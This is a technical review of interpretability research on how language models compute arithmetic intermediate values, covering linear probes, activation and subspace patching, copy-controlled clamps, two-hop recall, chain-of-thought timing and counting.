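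In their July 2026 study of heuristic neurons, Naganna and colleagues define the onset of computation as the first layer at which a linear probe on the last token predicts the answer with more than 50% accuracy. The onset was layer 19 in Llama-3-8B, layer 18 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 14 in Llama-3.2-1B. Within each model, it was the same for bare arithmetic, Python code and word problems.

This method assumes that the probe can read the answer as soon as the model has computed it, and not before. With the same threshold, the Qwen probe would date the answer to layer 20 at the latest, before patches can reliably transfer it. The Llama test is much harder to pass by guessing, though, because its probe chooses among nearly 1,000 answers instead of ten digits. The Llama date is also close to the result of interventions by Feucht and colleagues, who found the addition module in Llama 3.1 8B at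 layer 18. If Llama-3-8B adds at the same depth, the probe dates the sum one layer too late.

Researchers also have to choose an accuracy threshold. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats a layer as having a clear and stable representation of a value only when accuracy is at or near 100%. By that standard, Llama-3-8B might never qualify on bare arithmetic. The probe's accuracy peaked at 92.4%, at layer 29, even though Naganna and colleagues kept only problems that the model answers correctly.

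## Base-digit extraction: patching keys and values along one route

A probe can also decode a value that the model never uses at that position. This is hard to show in a model like Qwen because nobody knows which intermediate values its method requires. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a task whose formula suggests which intermediate values to look for.

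The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counted from 0 at the right. It has to output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. Since 255 = 15 × 16 + 15, both digits of 255 in base 16 are 15, and the prompt with N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1 has the answer 15. In general,

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. The formula suggests an algorithm with four stages:

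1. Raise the base to the power D: 16¹ = 16.
2. Divide N by the result: 255 / 16 = 15.94.
3. Round down: 15.
4. Take the remainder after division by B: 15 mod 16 = 15.

The standard prompt lists N, B and D in that order, followed by an output marker. D is a single digit, and its token is the first position that can attend to all three inputs. A model that works in stages could compute the quotient there, and the output positions could then read it.

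Darade and Thorat trained three networks from different random starting points, each with 10 layers and roughly 18 million parameters. N ranged from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. They tested the networks on number-base pairs missing from the training data, although each number had appeared with other bases and each base with other numbers. The networks got 99.83% of these right, so any failure to find the four stages can't be due to the networks not having learned the task.

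### Values that are readable before training

Linear probes gave evidence for the staged algorithm. They predicted the quotient from the residual stream at D's position with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

An R² of 0.96 doesn't require anything close to division, however. When D is 0, the quotient is N itself and can be as large as 999, but for higher D it is usually far smaller. In base 16, a probe that returned N when D was 0 and a constant otherwise would score above 0.99.

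Darade and Thorat also ran the probes on the networks before training. Some of the intermediate values were already highly readable, even though a regression on the three numbers N, B and D explained much less of the variation. An untrained transformer still mixes its inputs through attention and MLPs, and a probe can exploit some of those random mixtures. To isolate the effect of training, they calculated how much of the remaining gap it closed:

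gap closed = 100 × (R²(trained) − R²(untrained)) / (1 − R²(untrained))

A rise from 0.80 to 0.96, for example, would close 80% of the gap. Training made B^D easier to read at D's position in the early layers, refined the quotient in later layers, and made the answer readable at the output positions near the top of the network.

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) shows which numerical values are likely to be readable without training. Its models receive the digits of a number n and output n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd. In base 8, 173 is written as 255, and its output, 520, as 1010. The last two digits of the input determine its remainder after division by 16, whereas the first digit of the output can depend on carries from every position. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers for both values.

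| What the classifier reads | Remainder of n after division by 16 | First digit of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Input digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 85.2% |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100% | 99.5% |

The perfect scores for the remainder are not evidence of learning. Even for the output's first digit, the untrained encoder beats the raw digits by almost 25 percentage points, so Gomezjurado Gonzalez recommends comparing every probe with both baselines. Darade and Thorat's regression on raw inputs is a weaker baseline than her raw digits because it treats D as a quantity and can't single out the case where D is 0, so their untrained networks are the more useful comparison.

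The problem also affects probes for things other than digits. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for the drug-likeness of molecules scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, although only the trained network could generate good molecules.

### Blocking the route from D to the output

To find out what the model uses, Darade and Thorat examined the attention between D's position and the output. The model writes every answer as two decimal digits, such as "15" or "02". It predicts the first digit at the output marker and the second at the first digit's position.

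The first intervention blocked attention from these two positions to D's position. One series of tests extended the block upward from layer 0, and the other extended it downward from layer 9. The early layers mattered most. In a five-layer version of the model, blocking only layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy from 99.89% to 64.46%.

The output positions therefore depend on an early reading of D's position, which could supply D itself, the power B^D or the finished quotient.

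### Changing what the output reads

The second intervention was a route patch. At a chosen layer, the software computes the keys and values for D's position from the donor's residual stream instead of the base's, and only the output positions use them. The residual stream at D's position continues as in the base run, so a probe there would still decode the base prompt's quotient. The patch thus tests what the output positions read from D's position.

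Darade and Thorat first applied the patch in layer 1 alone, so the output positions still read the base's version in all other layers. They used pairs of prompts with the same N and B but different values of D and different answers. In the five-layer model, 63.43% of answers changed to the donor's, 21.42% stayed the same, and the rest matched neither prompt. So what the output positions read from D's position in layer 1 usually affected the answer more than what they read there in all other layers. Layer numbers start at 0, so D's position had passed through only one layer before the patch. But these donors can't distinguish D from the quotient, because changing D changes both.

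The third intervention replaced the keys and values in every layer, using donor prompts that differed from the base prompt in only one of the three inputs. In the table, the base prompt is N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1. The donors listed are examples, but the last column gives the results for all test pairs of that kind.

| Example donor | Donor's quotient, rounded down | Donor's answer | Measured effect of the patch |
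|---|---|---|---|
| N = 300, same B and D | 18 | 2 | 100% of answers unchanged |
| B = 10, same N and D | 25 | 5 | 100% of answers unchanged |
| D = 2, same N and B | 0 | 0 | 99.84% changed to the donor's answer |

In a model that followed the four stages, all three donors would have affected the answer. Suppose the output positions read the rounded quotient from D's position and took the remainder after dividing it by the base prompt's B. The first donor would then produce 18 mod 16 = 2. The second would produce 25 mod 16 = 9, which isn't the answer to either prompt. In the trained networks, the donor's N and B made no difference to the answer, even though the quotient could be read from the states that supplied the patched keys and values.

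### Which results the design guarantees

The 99.84% is the least informative figure in the table. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, prove that a patch of this kind must succeed in any transformer, including an untrained one. Take two prompts of equal length that differ only at certain positions. Process the base prompt, but at those positions replace the keys and values in every layer with the donor's. The proof goes up through the layers:

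1. All other positions start with the same tokens in both runs, so their embeddings agree.
2. If their states agree on entering a layer, they have the same queries as in the donor run. They also read the same keys and values, because those from the differing positions now come from the donor.
3. Their attention outputs therefore agree, and so do their MLP outputs and their states on entering the next layer.

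By the last layer, the final position has exactly the donor's state and makes the donor's prediction.

For this reason, Gao and Gao treat one of their own results only as a check on their software. They gave models example sentences labelled with invented words such as "foo" and "bar", then swapped the two words throughout the prompt. Patching the labels' keys and values in every layer reproduced the full effect of the swap in three models. Patching only part of the route is more informative. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. For the eight heads that read the labels most selectively, patching the values moved the answer toward the swapped label, while patching the keys moved it slightly the other way.

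When Darade and Thorat's donor differs only in D, the prompts differ at a single token, and the patch replaces that token's keys and values in every layer. The proof doesn't quite cover their experiment, because they patched only the output position producing the current digit, and the second digit can also depend on the first output position. Still, the patched run should closely reproduce the donor run. Its answer differed from the donor's in 0.16% of cases, close to the networks' ordinary error rate of 0.17%.

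The result for D is still useful as a positive control, because it shows that the patch reaches a route the model needs. The results for N and B are the real test, and there the answers never changed. The proof doesn't determine those results, because the donors differ from the base at the tokens of N or B, which the patch doesn't touch.

This is strong evidence against a quotient that travels from D's position to the output and determines the answer, but weaker evidence against any influence at all. Darade and Thorat counted whole answers instead of measuring logits, so they would have missed a small shift toward another digit. The output could also still read the base's N and B directly from their own positions, which could override a weak signal from D's position. Because the experiments replaced keys and values together, they don't show whether D acts by changing how much attention its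 position receives or what the output reads there.

The training data may explain why the output uses only D from this position. Darade and Thorat presented every training example in all six possible orders of N, B and D, to stop the networks from relying on fixed positions. In four of those orders, at least one of N and B comes after D, so the attention mask prevents D's position from holding a quotient. Taking D alone from there works in every order, whereas a staged algorithm would have to move the division to whichever input came last. Networks trained only on the standard order might therefore store the quotient at D's position and use it.

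Darade and Thorat suggest that shared weights explain why the quotient becomes easier to read there during training, even if the output doesn't use it. A transformer applies the same attention and MLP weights at every position, so layers that learn to combine N, B and D at the output may form similar combinations wherever all three inputs are visible.

### Where N, B and D come together

To trace the other inputs, Darade and Thorat searched backward from the output for the connections the networks need, where a connection is attention from one position to another. They blocked each candidate in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on. They kept a connection if blocking it lowered accuracy on the validation examples by more than two percentage points, and kept further layers as long as each caused a large enough additional drop. They then searched backward from each position they found.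 Finally, they fixed the circuit and tested it on new examples with the competing connections blocked.

The circuit common to the networks has 17 connections. In it, N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes and combine late, which matches the patching results. The search is a weaker test than patching, though, because blocking connections one at a time can miss redundant ones. Darade and Thorat describe the result as a sufficient circuit, not a minimal or unique one.

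D's position carries D, and most of the computation must happen at the output positions. The experiments don't break that computation into steps or locate it in a particular layer or MLP. Once N, B and D have arrived at the output positions, the networks may calculate a power, a quotient and a remainder in turn. They may also use a collection of partial rules, like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama, or something else.

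Mamidanna and colleagues found a similar division of labour in Llama-3-8B, which can keep three numbers at their own tokens and add them at the last one. This agreement is encouraging because Darade and Thorat's evidence comes from small networks that do only one task. The five-layer version showed the same pattern as the three larger networks, but it was also trained on all six input orders.

### A state that only one kind of training puts to use

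Whether a model uses a readable value can depend on what its training required it to write. In June 2026, researchers tested this with a puzzle in which a sequence of moves changes a three-bit state. Two bits are easy to follow because every move flips exactly one of them. The third, the phase, flips only for certain combinations of move and current state, so the order of the moves matters.

The experiment compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: the pretrained model, one trained to give only the final state, and one trained to write out the state after every move. At test time, all three received a prompt that included the states so far. A probe could read the current phase perfectly in each model, which was expected because the phase was the token at the probed position.

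A subspace patch at layer 12 then replaced the internal representation of the phase with its opposite and left the text unchanged. Suppose the phase is 1 and the next move flips it. The next phase should normally be 0, but a model that uses the patched phase should write 1. The model trained on running states followed the patched phase in 80% of held-out cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 93% and 94%. The pretrained and final-answer versions of Mistral scored between 44% and 54%, close to chance.

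The failure of those two versions is less surprising than the unused quotient in base-digit extraction. Neither version had learned to continue a written list of states. Under the first set of rules, probes of their Qwen counterparts could predict the next phase barely better than chance at any layer. The two versions may have ignored the current phase because they weren't working out the next one. The base-digit networks, by contrast, solve their task almost perfectly without using the quotient at D's position.

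The positive result needed a further control, because a patch could have carried over the donor's next phase instead of its current one. The researchers therefore took states from donor prompts whose next move led to a different phase than the base prompt's move would. The model trained on running states followed the base's move in 80% of cases under the first rules and 90% under the second, so it was evidently applying that move to the patched phase rather than copying the donor's next phase.

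Blocking attention in Qwen showed how the phase reached the next prediction. Under the first set of rules, one connection at layer 22 from the current phase to the position that predicts the next phase accounted for 94% of the effect. Under the second set, the strongest connection accounted for only 24%, and four connections together accounted for 69%. Under both sets, one or two directions in the residual stream were enough to change the phase, so a value can take up very little of a state and still reach the output by several routes.

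## Two-step problems: was the intermediate value copied, mixed or computed?

In the phase puzzle, the researchers patched a value that was written in the prompt. Many problems also need a value that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, to answer "a = 1 + b; b = 3 + 2; a?" with 6, a model has to work out that b is 5, unless it knows a shortcut.

If a probe reads 5 from the model's states, the model may have computed b. Alternatively, the states may contain only copies of the 3 and the 2, from which the probe can partly compute the 5 itself, or the model may have mixed the two digits in some arbitrary way that makes many combinations of them readable. Merin (2026) developed tests to tell these cases apart in *Present but Hard to Read*, revised in November 2026 as *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. Merin worked alone as an independent researcher but fixed the decision rules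 for most of the main experiments before running them.

### A copied digit that ordinary probes miss

The tests start with a value that must have come from the question. Merin took word problems and made ten copies of each, identical except for the last digit of one number. Prompts that differ in a single token are called minimal pairs. As a simplification, suppose the state at the last prompt token is

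h(q, d) = c(q) + u(d)

where c(q) depends on the rest of question q and u(d) is a small trace of the digit d. Subtracting the average of the ten states removes c(q) and leaves only the trace, measured from its own average. A linear classifier trained on other questions can then read the digit, provided that the trace looks much the same in every question.

With this method, the digit could be read at the last prompt token with an average accuracy of 88% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 79% in Ouro-2.6B, a looped model that runs the same layers several times. Chance accuracy is 10%. An ordinary probe uses one prompt at a time, so it has to separate u(d) from c(q), which varies far more along the same directions. Merin trained such probes on up to 45,249 questions. The best accuracy was 52%, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and the best in Ouro-2.6B was 31%.

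Minimal pairs can establish that the digit is present, but unlike a probe, they can't decode it from a single new prompt, because they need other versions of the same question. Even so, the gap between the two methods makes a failed probe poor evidence that a copied value is absent.

A successful probe isn't good evidence of computation either, because information from irrelevant tokens can be decoded too. Merin added to the problems a sentence about a nearby park with 43 red benches. In Ouro-1.4B, both the number and the colour could be decoded at the last prompt token using minimal pairs, with at least 96% accuracy, but changing the number altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6% of the groups of copies.

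These experiments also give another reason to prefer swapped prompts to noise in causal tracing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Merin replaced the digit with random words or added noise to its embedding, and the two kinds of change were about equally large at the input. But most of the noise did not reach the last token. An ordinary probe there could tell the words apart with 24% to 74% accuracy, depending on the layer, but the noise vectors with only 11% to 15%.

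### Ruling out copies and mixtures

For the problem with b = 3 + 2, the first step is to find out how well a probe could do with nothing but copies of the two digits. If a state holds separate copies of d₁ and d₂, any score that a linear probe computes from it has the form S(d₁, d₂) = F(d₁) + G(d₂). It follows that

S(2, 2) + S(3, 3) = S(2, 3) + S(3, 2)

Suppose the probe must give a positive score when the sum of the digits is even and a negative score when it is odd. Both sums on the left are even and both on the right are odd, so the left side would have to be positive and the right side negative. No linear probe can do this from separate copies.

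However, a probe can partly predict some labels from copies of the input digits alone. Merin therefore trains the same kind of probe on simple codes for the digits instead of the model's states, and its accuracy is the copy ceiling. If a probe on the model's states beats this ceiling, that shows the model has combined the digits.

The labels are remainders after division by 5 instead of last digits, because the last digits of d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ are always both odd or both even (here 5 and 1). A state that held the difference would therefore make the last digit of the sum easier to guess. In a simulated state that held only copies of the inputs and the answer digit, one combination scored 14 percentage points above its ceiling when the label was the last digit. With remainders after division by 5, every combination stayed within 4 points of its ceiling.

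Combining the digits is still not the same as computing b. The untrained networks in the base-digit experiments also mixed their inputs, and a generic mixture can make the sum and the difference readable at once. Merin therefore compares plus problems with minus problems, such as "b = 3 − 2". Let D₊ be the sum's lead over the difference on plus problems, and D₋ the difference's lead over the sum on minus problems. The operation swap measures

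I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

If the states favour differences by 4 points regardless of the operation, then D₊ = −4, D₋ = 4 and I = 0. If they favour whichever value the problem needs by 4 points, then I = 4.

### A test that failed its own control

In the first version of the swap, D₊ and D₋ were differences in probe accuracy above the copy ceiling, and the quantity *I* had to reach 5 points to pass. Merin tried this version on a case where the answer was known. Qwen2.5-7B wrote out both steps, as in "b = 5, a = 6", and the test used the state just before the model wrote the 5. The model must have b by then, but *I* was only 1.7 points.

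This is probably because probes could read almost everything there. They read even random functions of the two operands with 99% to 100% accuracy, so they could not read the needed value noticeably better. The early results from this version of the swap are therefore weak evidence, especially the null results.

The replacement first removes from the states whatever copies of the inputs can predict (and the answer too, where the answer reveals b). It then measures how much of the remaining variance the sum and the difference each explain. The new score is I/N, where N is the average share explained by the needed value. To set a pass mark, Merin ran the test on 420 synthetic datasets that contained copies and random mixtures but no intermediate value, and chose 0.30. None of 420 fresh datasets passed.

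Two real controls passed, with scores of 0.65 where Qwen2.5-7B was about to write a and 0.48 where Mistral-7B was about to write b. The Mistral-7B control was a later replacement for one planned in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved only 78% of the problems, below the required 80%. In both successful controls the model was about to write the value, so they don't show that the swap can detect a fainter value many tokens earlier.

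### Patching b without its inputs

The swap tests only whether b is present, so Merin clamps b to test whether the model uses it. The directions for b come from the average state for each value of b. Because b depends on d₂, these averages also contain traces of d₂. A patch along these directions could therefore change the answer by giving the model another operand to add.

The copy-controlled clamp avoids this by applying a subspace patch only along the directions for b that remain after removing those for the copied digit.

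The directions are fitted to averages rather than to the success of a patch, so they are less prone to the subspace patching illusion. However, if the model stores b in nearly the same directions as its inputs, removing the copy also removes most of b.

Merin tested this in five small transformers trained to combine x and z into a hidden value s, which they needed eight tokens later for the answer. Distributed alignment search had already found s at the semicolon after z. A clamp there changed the answer to the donor's more often than a random patch did, by 60 to 98 percentage points. The clamp had no such effect in networks trained on a similar task that doesn't require s.

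By contrast, the operation swap was positive at every position tested in the five networks that needed s. These positions included filler tokens where s was readable but the clamp had no effect. A positive swap is therefore evidence that a value is present, but not that the model uses it.

Those clamps removed a copy of only one input and fitted the directions for all the values jointly. A further study used the simpler averages and removed the directions for both x and z, which left only 26% to 44% of the directions for s. This clamp clearly detected s in only three of the five networks. In another network it gave a clear negative, even though patching the full directions for s changed the answer in 97% of pairs. A null result from a copy-controlled clamp is therefore informative only if most of the value's directions remain after the removal.

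### The country between a city and a capital

A two-hop question has an intermediate value that the text doesn't contain. For example, a pretrained model asked for the capital of the country Lyon is in can recall France and then Paris, without writing "France".

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced two-step recall in six LLaMA and Pythia models, using questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They excluded questions that a model could answer without the first entity or without the first relation, then inserted the model's internal states into a prompt that invites it to name and describe an entity. When the model had answered correctly, a state at "Imagine" led it to name the intermediate entity (here John Lennon) in 46% to 75% of cases, and states at the last token led it to name the final answer (here Yoko Ono) in 71% to 86%. In LLaMA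 3 8B, the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5.

"Hopping Too Late" suggests that models fail some two-step questions because they finish the first step too late, when the remaining layers lack the knowledge needed for the second. The paper tests this by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position, then letting the model continue. Up to 66% of wrong answers became correct for at least one pair of layers. This supports the explanation, but the figure counts a question as corrected if any of the many pairs tried worked, so it doesn't measure how well a single pair would work across questions.

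These experiments show that the intermediate entity can be read from a state, but not which copies of it the model uses. Merin tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with 1,038 cities in 25 countries, using only cities that the model could place in the correct country. Each patch came from a city in another country and covered layers 8, 12 and 16. The table gives the share of pairs in which patching changed the answer to the capital of the donor city's country.

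| What the patch replaces | At the city's token | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Directions for the country, without the copied name | 79% | 0% |
| Directions for the copied name | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions | 0% | 0% |

At the city's token, the clamp worked nearly as well as replacing everything, so the model evidently gets the country from that position. Patches between cities in the same country almost never changed the answer, as expected if the answer depends on the country.

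The country was just as readable at the last token, with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 up. But in a pilot study, replacing the whole state there moved at most 5% of answers at any tested layer up to 20. At layer 24 it moved all of them, presumably because the state contained the capital by then. Probing alone would not have revealed this difference between the two positions.

The model may still use the country at the last token, despite the zeros there. Later layers still read the city's token, which the patch left unchanged, and this could override the patched country. The experiment does show that changing the country at the last token is not enough to change the answer. It also complicates Biran and colleagues' account, in which information about the intermediate entity moves to the last position before the second hop. Some of what they decoded there may have been a copy that the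 model didn't need, although their models and questions were different.

This is an easy positive control for the clamp because the country's code barely overlaps with the city name's code. Removing the name leaves 99% of the country's code. The intermediate value of a sum is much harder to separate from its inputs.

### Does the model have the sub-answer before it starts to write?

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, asked when a model forms its answer if it writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) first. It might have the answer before it writes the steps that lead there, or it might calculate the answer as it writes. The final version of the paper appeared in 2026 as *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*.

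The researchers studied nine models on short arithmetic problems like the one about a and b, and trained a probe for every position and layer. They counted a value as derived once a probe could read it with 90% accuracy. Before the chain of thought began, probes read the sub-answer b with 50.5% accuracy and the answer a with 17.9%. Within the chain, accuracy rose to 95–100%. Patching states in the question barely affected the chain. The researchers concluded that the models work out both values while writing.

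Merin repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, one of the nine models, at one level of difficulty. The probes did somewhat better, with 64% accuracy for b and 32% for a, but both were again far below the 90% threshold. That threshold is a weak part of the argument. At the last prompt token, the same kind of probe read the first operand with only 59% accuracy, although minimal pairs read it perfectly. The threshold would therefore wrongly imply that the first operand was no longer represented there.

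The patches more directly support Kudo and colleagues' account, at least of what the chain uses. Their chain format repeats the equation for b before solving it. In a quick check on 40 pairs, Merin replaced the whole state from layer 12 up, either at the end of b's equation in the question or at the last prompt token. The value the model wrote for b never changed, so the model evidently worked from the equation it had just repeated.

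In a shorter format, where the chain goes straight to "b = 5", the model has to use the question itself. Replacing the state at the end of b's equation changed the written b in 96% of pairs. But that position is the token for the second operand, and replacing only the directions for this operand's digit worked just as well. When the digit directions were removed from the directions for b, replacing the rest changed the output in only 2% of pairs, even though 75% to 85% of the directions for b remained. So the chain mostly takes an operand from the question rather than an already computed value of b.

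### A prediction that neither prompt contains

The task is harder when the model must answer immediately, without writing b. Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of such problems, compared with 77.8% in the original study. Kudo and colleagues could read b before the answer with 69.1% accuracy, and Merin could read it at the last token before the answer digit with 74% accuracy.

A first series of clamps was inconclusive. If k (the 1 in "a = 1 + b") stays the same, b can be worked out from the answer, so Merin had to remove the directions for the answer as well as those for the copied digit. That left only 35% to 54% of the directions for b, about the level at which clamps in the small networks had failed to detect a value the network was using.

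The solution was to choose donors with the same answer, as Stolfo and colleagues did for sums of two numbers. The two kinds of donor below illustrate the design.

| Prompt | Question | b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | a = 1 + b; b = 3 + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Equal-answer donor | a = 2 + b; b = 3 + 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Different-answer donor | a = 1 + b; b = 3 + 1 | 4 | 5 |

If a patch carries b from the equal-answer donor into the base run, the model should add the base's 1 to the donor's 4 and answer 5. If the patched site instead holds the finished answer, which is 6 for both prompts, the output should stay at 6.

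With these pairs, a new clamp had to remove only the copied inputs, which left 85% of the directions for b. At the end of b's equation, replacing the whole state produced the predicted answer in 87% of pairs, and replacing the directions for the second operand did so in 88%. Replacing what remained of the directions for b did so in 4%. That is more than with random directions, but it means a sub-answer can explain little of the effect at this position.

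The model might still form b later, at one of the five tokens between the equation and the answer: the semicolon, the letter and question mark of "a?", and the "a" and "=" that begin the answer line. Patching these tokens one at a time could miss a value that the model keeps in several places, so Merin replaced the whole states at all five together, after every layer, in 1,000 pairs of each type. This relay test doesn't assume which directions the model uses to store b.

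The table shows the share of pairs in which the model produced the predicted answer, which for different-answer donors is the donor's answer. "First" and "second" refer to the operand of b that differs between the two prompts.

| Whole states replaced | Equal answers, first | Equal answers, second | Different answers, first | Different answers, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tokens after b's equation | 0.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
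| The differing operand's own token | 90% | 88% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| "=" alone | – | – | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| The other four tokens | – | – | 1.1% | 2.0% |

In the equal-answer pairs, the five tokens supply almost nothing that acts as a separate b or as an operand from which the model could still compute b. The 90% and 88% for the operands' own tokens are a positive control, because the model must combine the donor's operand with the base's k to reach an answer that neither prompt has. The 99.8% and 99.9% are less informative, because Gao and Gao's proof nearly guarantees them when the prompts differ at a single token.

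The second operand's token is the one remaining place where the model could store b before the end of the equation. When the prompts differ in the first operand, this token comes after it and could hold the sum. Replacing the token's states produced the predicted answer in 6% of equal-answer pairs, so any effect through this token is weak at most.

The different-answer pairs were added later, because a donor with the same answer can't reveal whether a finished answer is already stored at one of the five tokens. Their result falls between the thresholds Merin had set for a clear negative (an upper bound below 2%) and a clear positive (at least 10%). Most of the effect comes from "=", the token just before the answer position, and patching all five tokens at a single layer had hardly any effect below layer 20. Both findings come from an analysis done after the main result was known. They don't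 show what "=" holds, because k is the same in both prompts, so the donor's operand, its b and its finished answer would all produce the same output.

### When the answer comes together

Single-layer patches show when the operands stop affecting the answer. In equal-answer pairs that differ in the first operand, replacing that operand's state still produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases after layer 22 of 28, but in only 2% after layer 23. The second operand's effect faded more gradually and was also nearly gone by layer 23. The answer position therefore depends on the operands until very late, whereas in Llama-3-8B the last token collects the numbers for a sum about halfway through the network.

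When the donor had a different answer, replacing the state at the answer position after layer 23 produced the donor's answer in 76% of pairs that differed in the first operand and 95% of those that differed in the second. As in the toy adder, this may show only that the operands had reached that position. An ordinary probe reads the answer there with 42% accuracy after layer 20, 77% after layer 24 and 85% after layer 28, which suggests that the model finishes computing the answer at about the same depth. Batson's patches for multiplication in this model also first worked fully at layer 24.

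The equal-answer pairs show a short intermediate stage. When the second operand differed, replacing the answer position's state produced the predicted mixed answer in 26% of cases after layer 22 and in none after layer 24. So at layer 22 the position sometimes held either the donor's second operand or a value of b based on it, while k still came from the base prompt. This patch doesn't distinguish the two possibilities because the prompts share the first operand.

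For direct answers, these results fit the view of Kudo and colleagues that the model doesn't have a sub-answer ready when it finishes reading the question. They don't show that it ever computes b as a separate step. Merin points out that reading the operands late would also fit a memorised table that maps k and the two digits directly to the answer. Such a table is plausible here because the problems use single digits that sum to at most 7. The relay tests cover only one model and only problems that it answers correctly.

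Kudo and colleagues also suggest that the sub-answer is probably missing from the model's states when a direct answer is wrong. The new data don't settle this. The probe read b slightly better on wrong answers (77%) than on right ones (73%), but two thirds of the wrong answers came from problems with two subtractions, where b is easiest to read. Among problems with the same operations, the probe did about 4 points worse on wrong answers, but the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero.

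### A looped model with a readable sum

Ouro-1.4B can run its 24 layers up to four times before it produces a token, which might let it do intermediate steps without writing them out. In one of the problems Merin gave it, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, and the model has to work out how many are left. The answer is 47, and the intermediate sum, 60, is never written.

Just before Ouro wrote the last digit, the intermediate value that the problem needed explained more of the variance in its state than the alternative did. After the copies and the answer's last digit were removed, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variance on problems that began with an addition, and the difference explained 0.4%. On problems that began with a subtraction, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%. The I/N score was 0.63, well above the pass mark, but the signal is tiny. By comparison,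 a value that a model is about to write explains 11% to 15%.

Even a genuine signal for the intermediate value has two possible explanations. The sum of the first two numbers always equals the answer plus the third number (60 = 47 + 13), so Ouro may have computed 60 on the way to 47, or it may have found 47 and mixed the 13 back in. Both explanations give the same last digit on every problem, so no choice of probe label can distinguish them.

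Merin therefore clamped the sum at the donor's value from the first loop through the third, but this changed the written digit to the donor's in only about 4% of pairs. Replacing the sum's directions only after the third loop did so in 1.7%, less than the 3.2% for the irrelevant difference, while replacing the answer's directions at that point did so in 90%. The first version of the paper concluded that the sum is readable but not used.

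The revision withdraws that conclusion. In the small transformers, directions for the unneeded combination moved the answer about as often as those for the needed one, so the difference was a poor control for the sum. With random directions as the only control, the effect of the sum in Ouro is slightly above zero, at 1.7 percentage points after the third loop and 3.9 points with the longer clamp. Whether Ouro uses the sum remains unresolved.

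## Counting: a total carried across many positions

Unlike the numbers in a sum or a two-step problem, a count of identical items has no token of its own for later positions to read, because each item only adds one to the total. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave 205 models strings of repeated items and asked how many there were. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Capacity depends on how the list is written. One model counted the letter "a" up to 89 with commas between the items, but only up to 19 with section signs.

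They then looked for the count inside six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In most of these experiments, the models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

### A readable count that doesn't move the answer

At the final token of the prompt, a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of at least 0.94 in every model and at every depth tested. At each model's best layer, which was an early one, the prediction rounded to the correct whole number in 69% to 96% of cases.

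Dai and Fan then clamped the final token's state along the probe's direction to other counts within the model's range. The answer stayed the same at almost every layer in every model. The edits were sizable; in the last layer of one model, a clamp of twenty counts moved the state by 57% of the distance between genuine count states. The only exception was gpt-oss-120b, where extreme targets in the last two tested layers sometimes changed the answer to the same number regardless of the target.

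In the last layer, the final token's whole state must carry the answer, and swapping in a donor's state transferred the first token of the donor's answer in all 20 trials per model. The swap worked just as well when the donor's count direction was removed. But that direction accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared difference between two count states, so removing it leaves the donor's state almost intact. The experiment shows that the count direction doesn't carry the answer, but it doesn't identify which part of the state does.

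This null result also needs a positive control. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), a study of text-to-speech models, withdrew its causal conclusions because its control failed. Patching the count direction had no effect, but the same kind of patch along a direction that one of the models decodes perfectly moved the output by at most 1.3% of what a full transfer did. Dai and Fan's null result is more informative because patching a different part of the final token's state, described below, does change the answer, even though that part contains only 1% to 26% of the squared difference.

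The probe may have read the prompt's length instead of a count, since the two rise together in a list of identical items. Dai and Fan mixed the target with other items so that count and length varied separately. New probes could then read count and length along separate directions, but the probe trained on lists of identical items no longer worked.

### Shifting the count at every item

The model might use the count at the items, before anything reaches the final token. To test this, Dai and Fan found the part of the items' states that varies along the list. At every item from a chosen one onward, they replaced this part with the one normally found a few places later or earlier. With a shift of four, for example, item 12 gets the part that item 16 normally has. If the model relied entirely on this part, the answer would rise by four, a slope of 1 per place shifted.

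The table gives the slopes at the layers that responded, or at the most responsive layer in models with no clear response. One control applies a shift of the same size in a random direction, and the other applies the count shift only at the final token.

| Model | Layer | Count shift at every item | Random shift | Final token only | Count shift beyond capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
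| gpt-oss-20b | 17 of 24 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| gemma-4-26b | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
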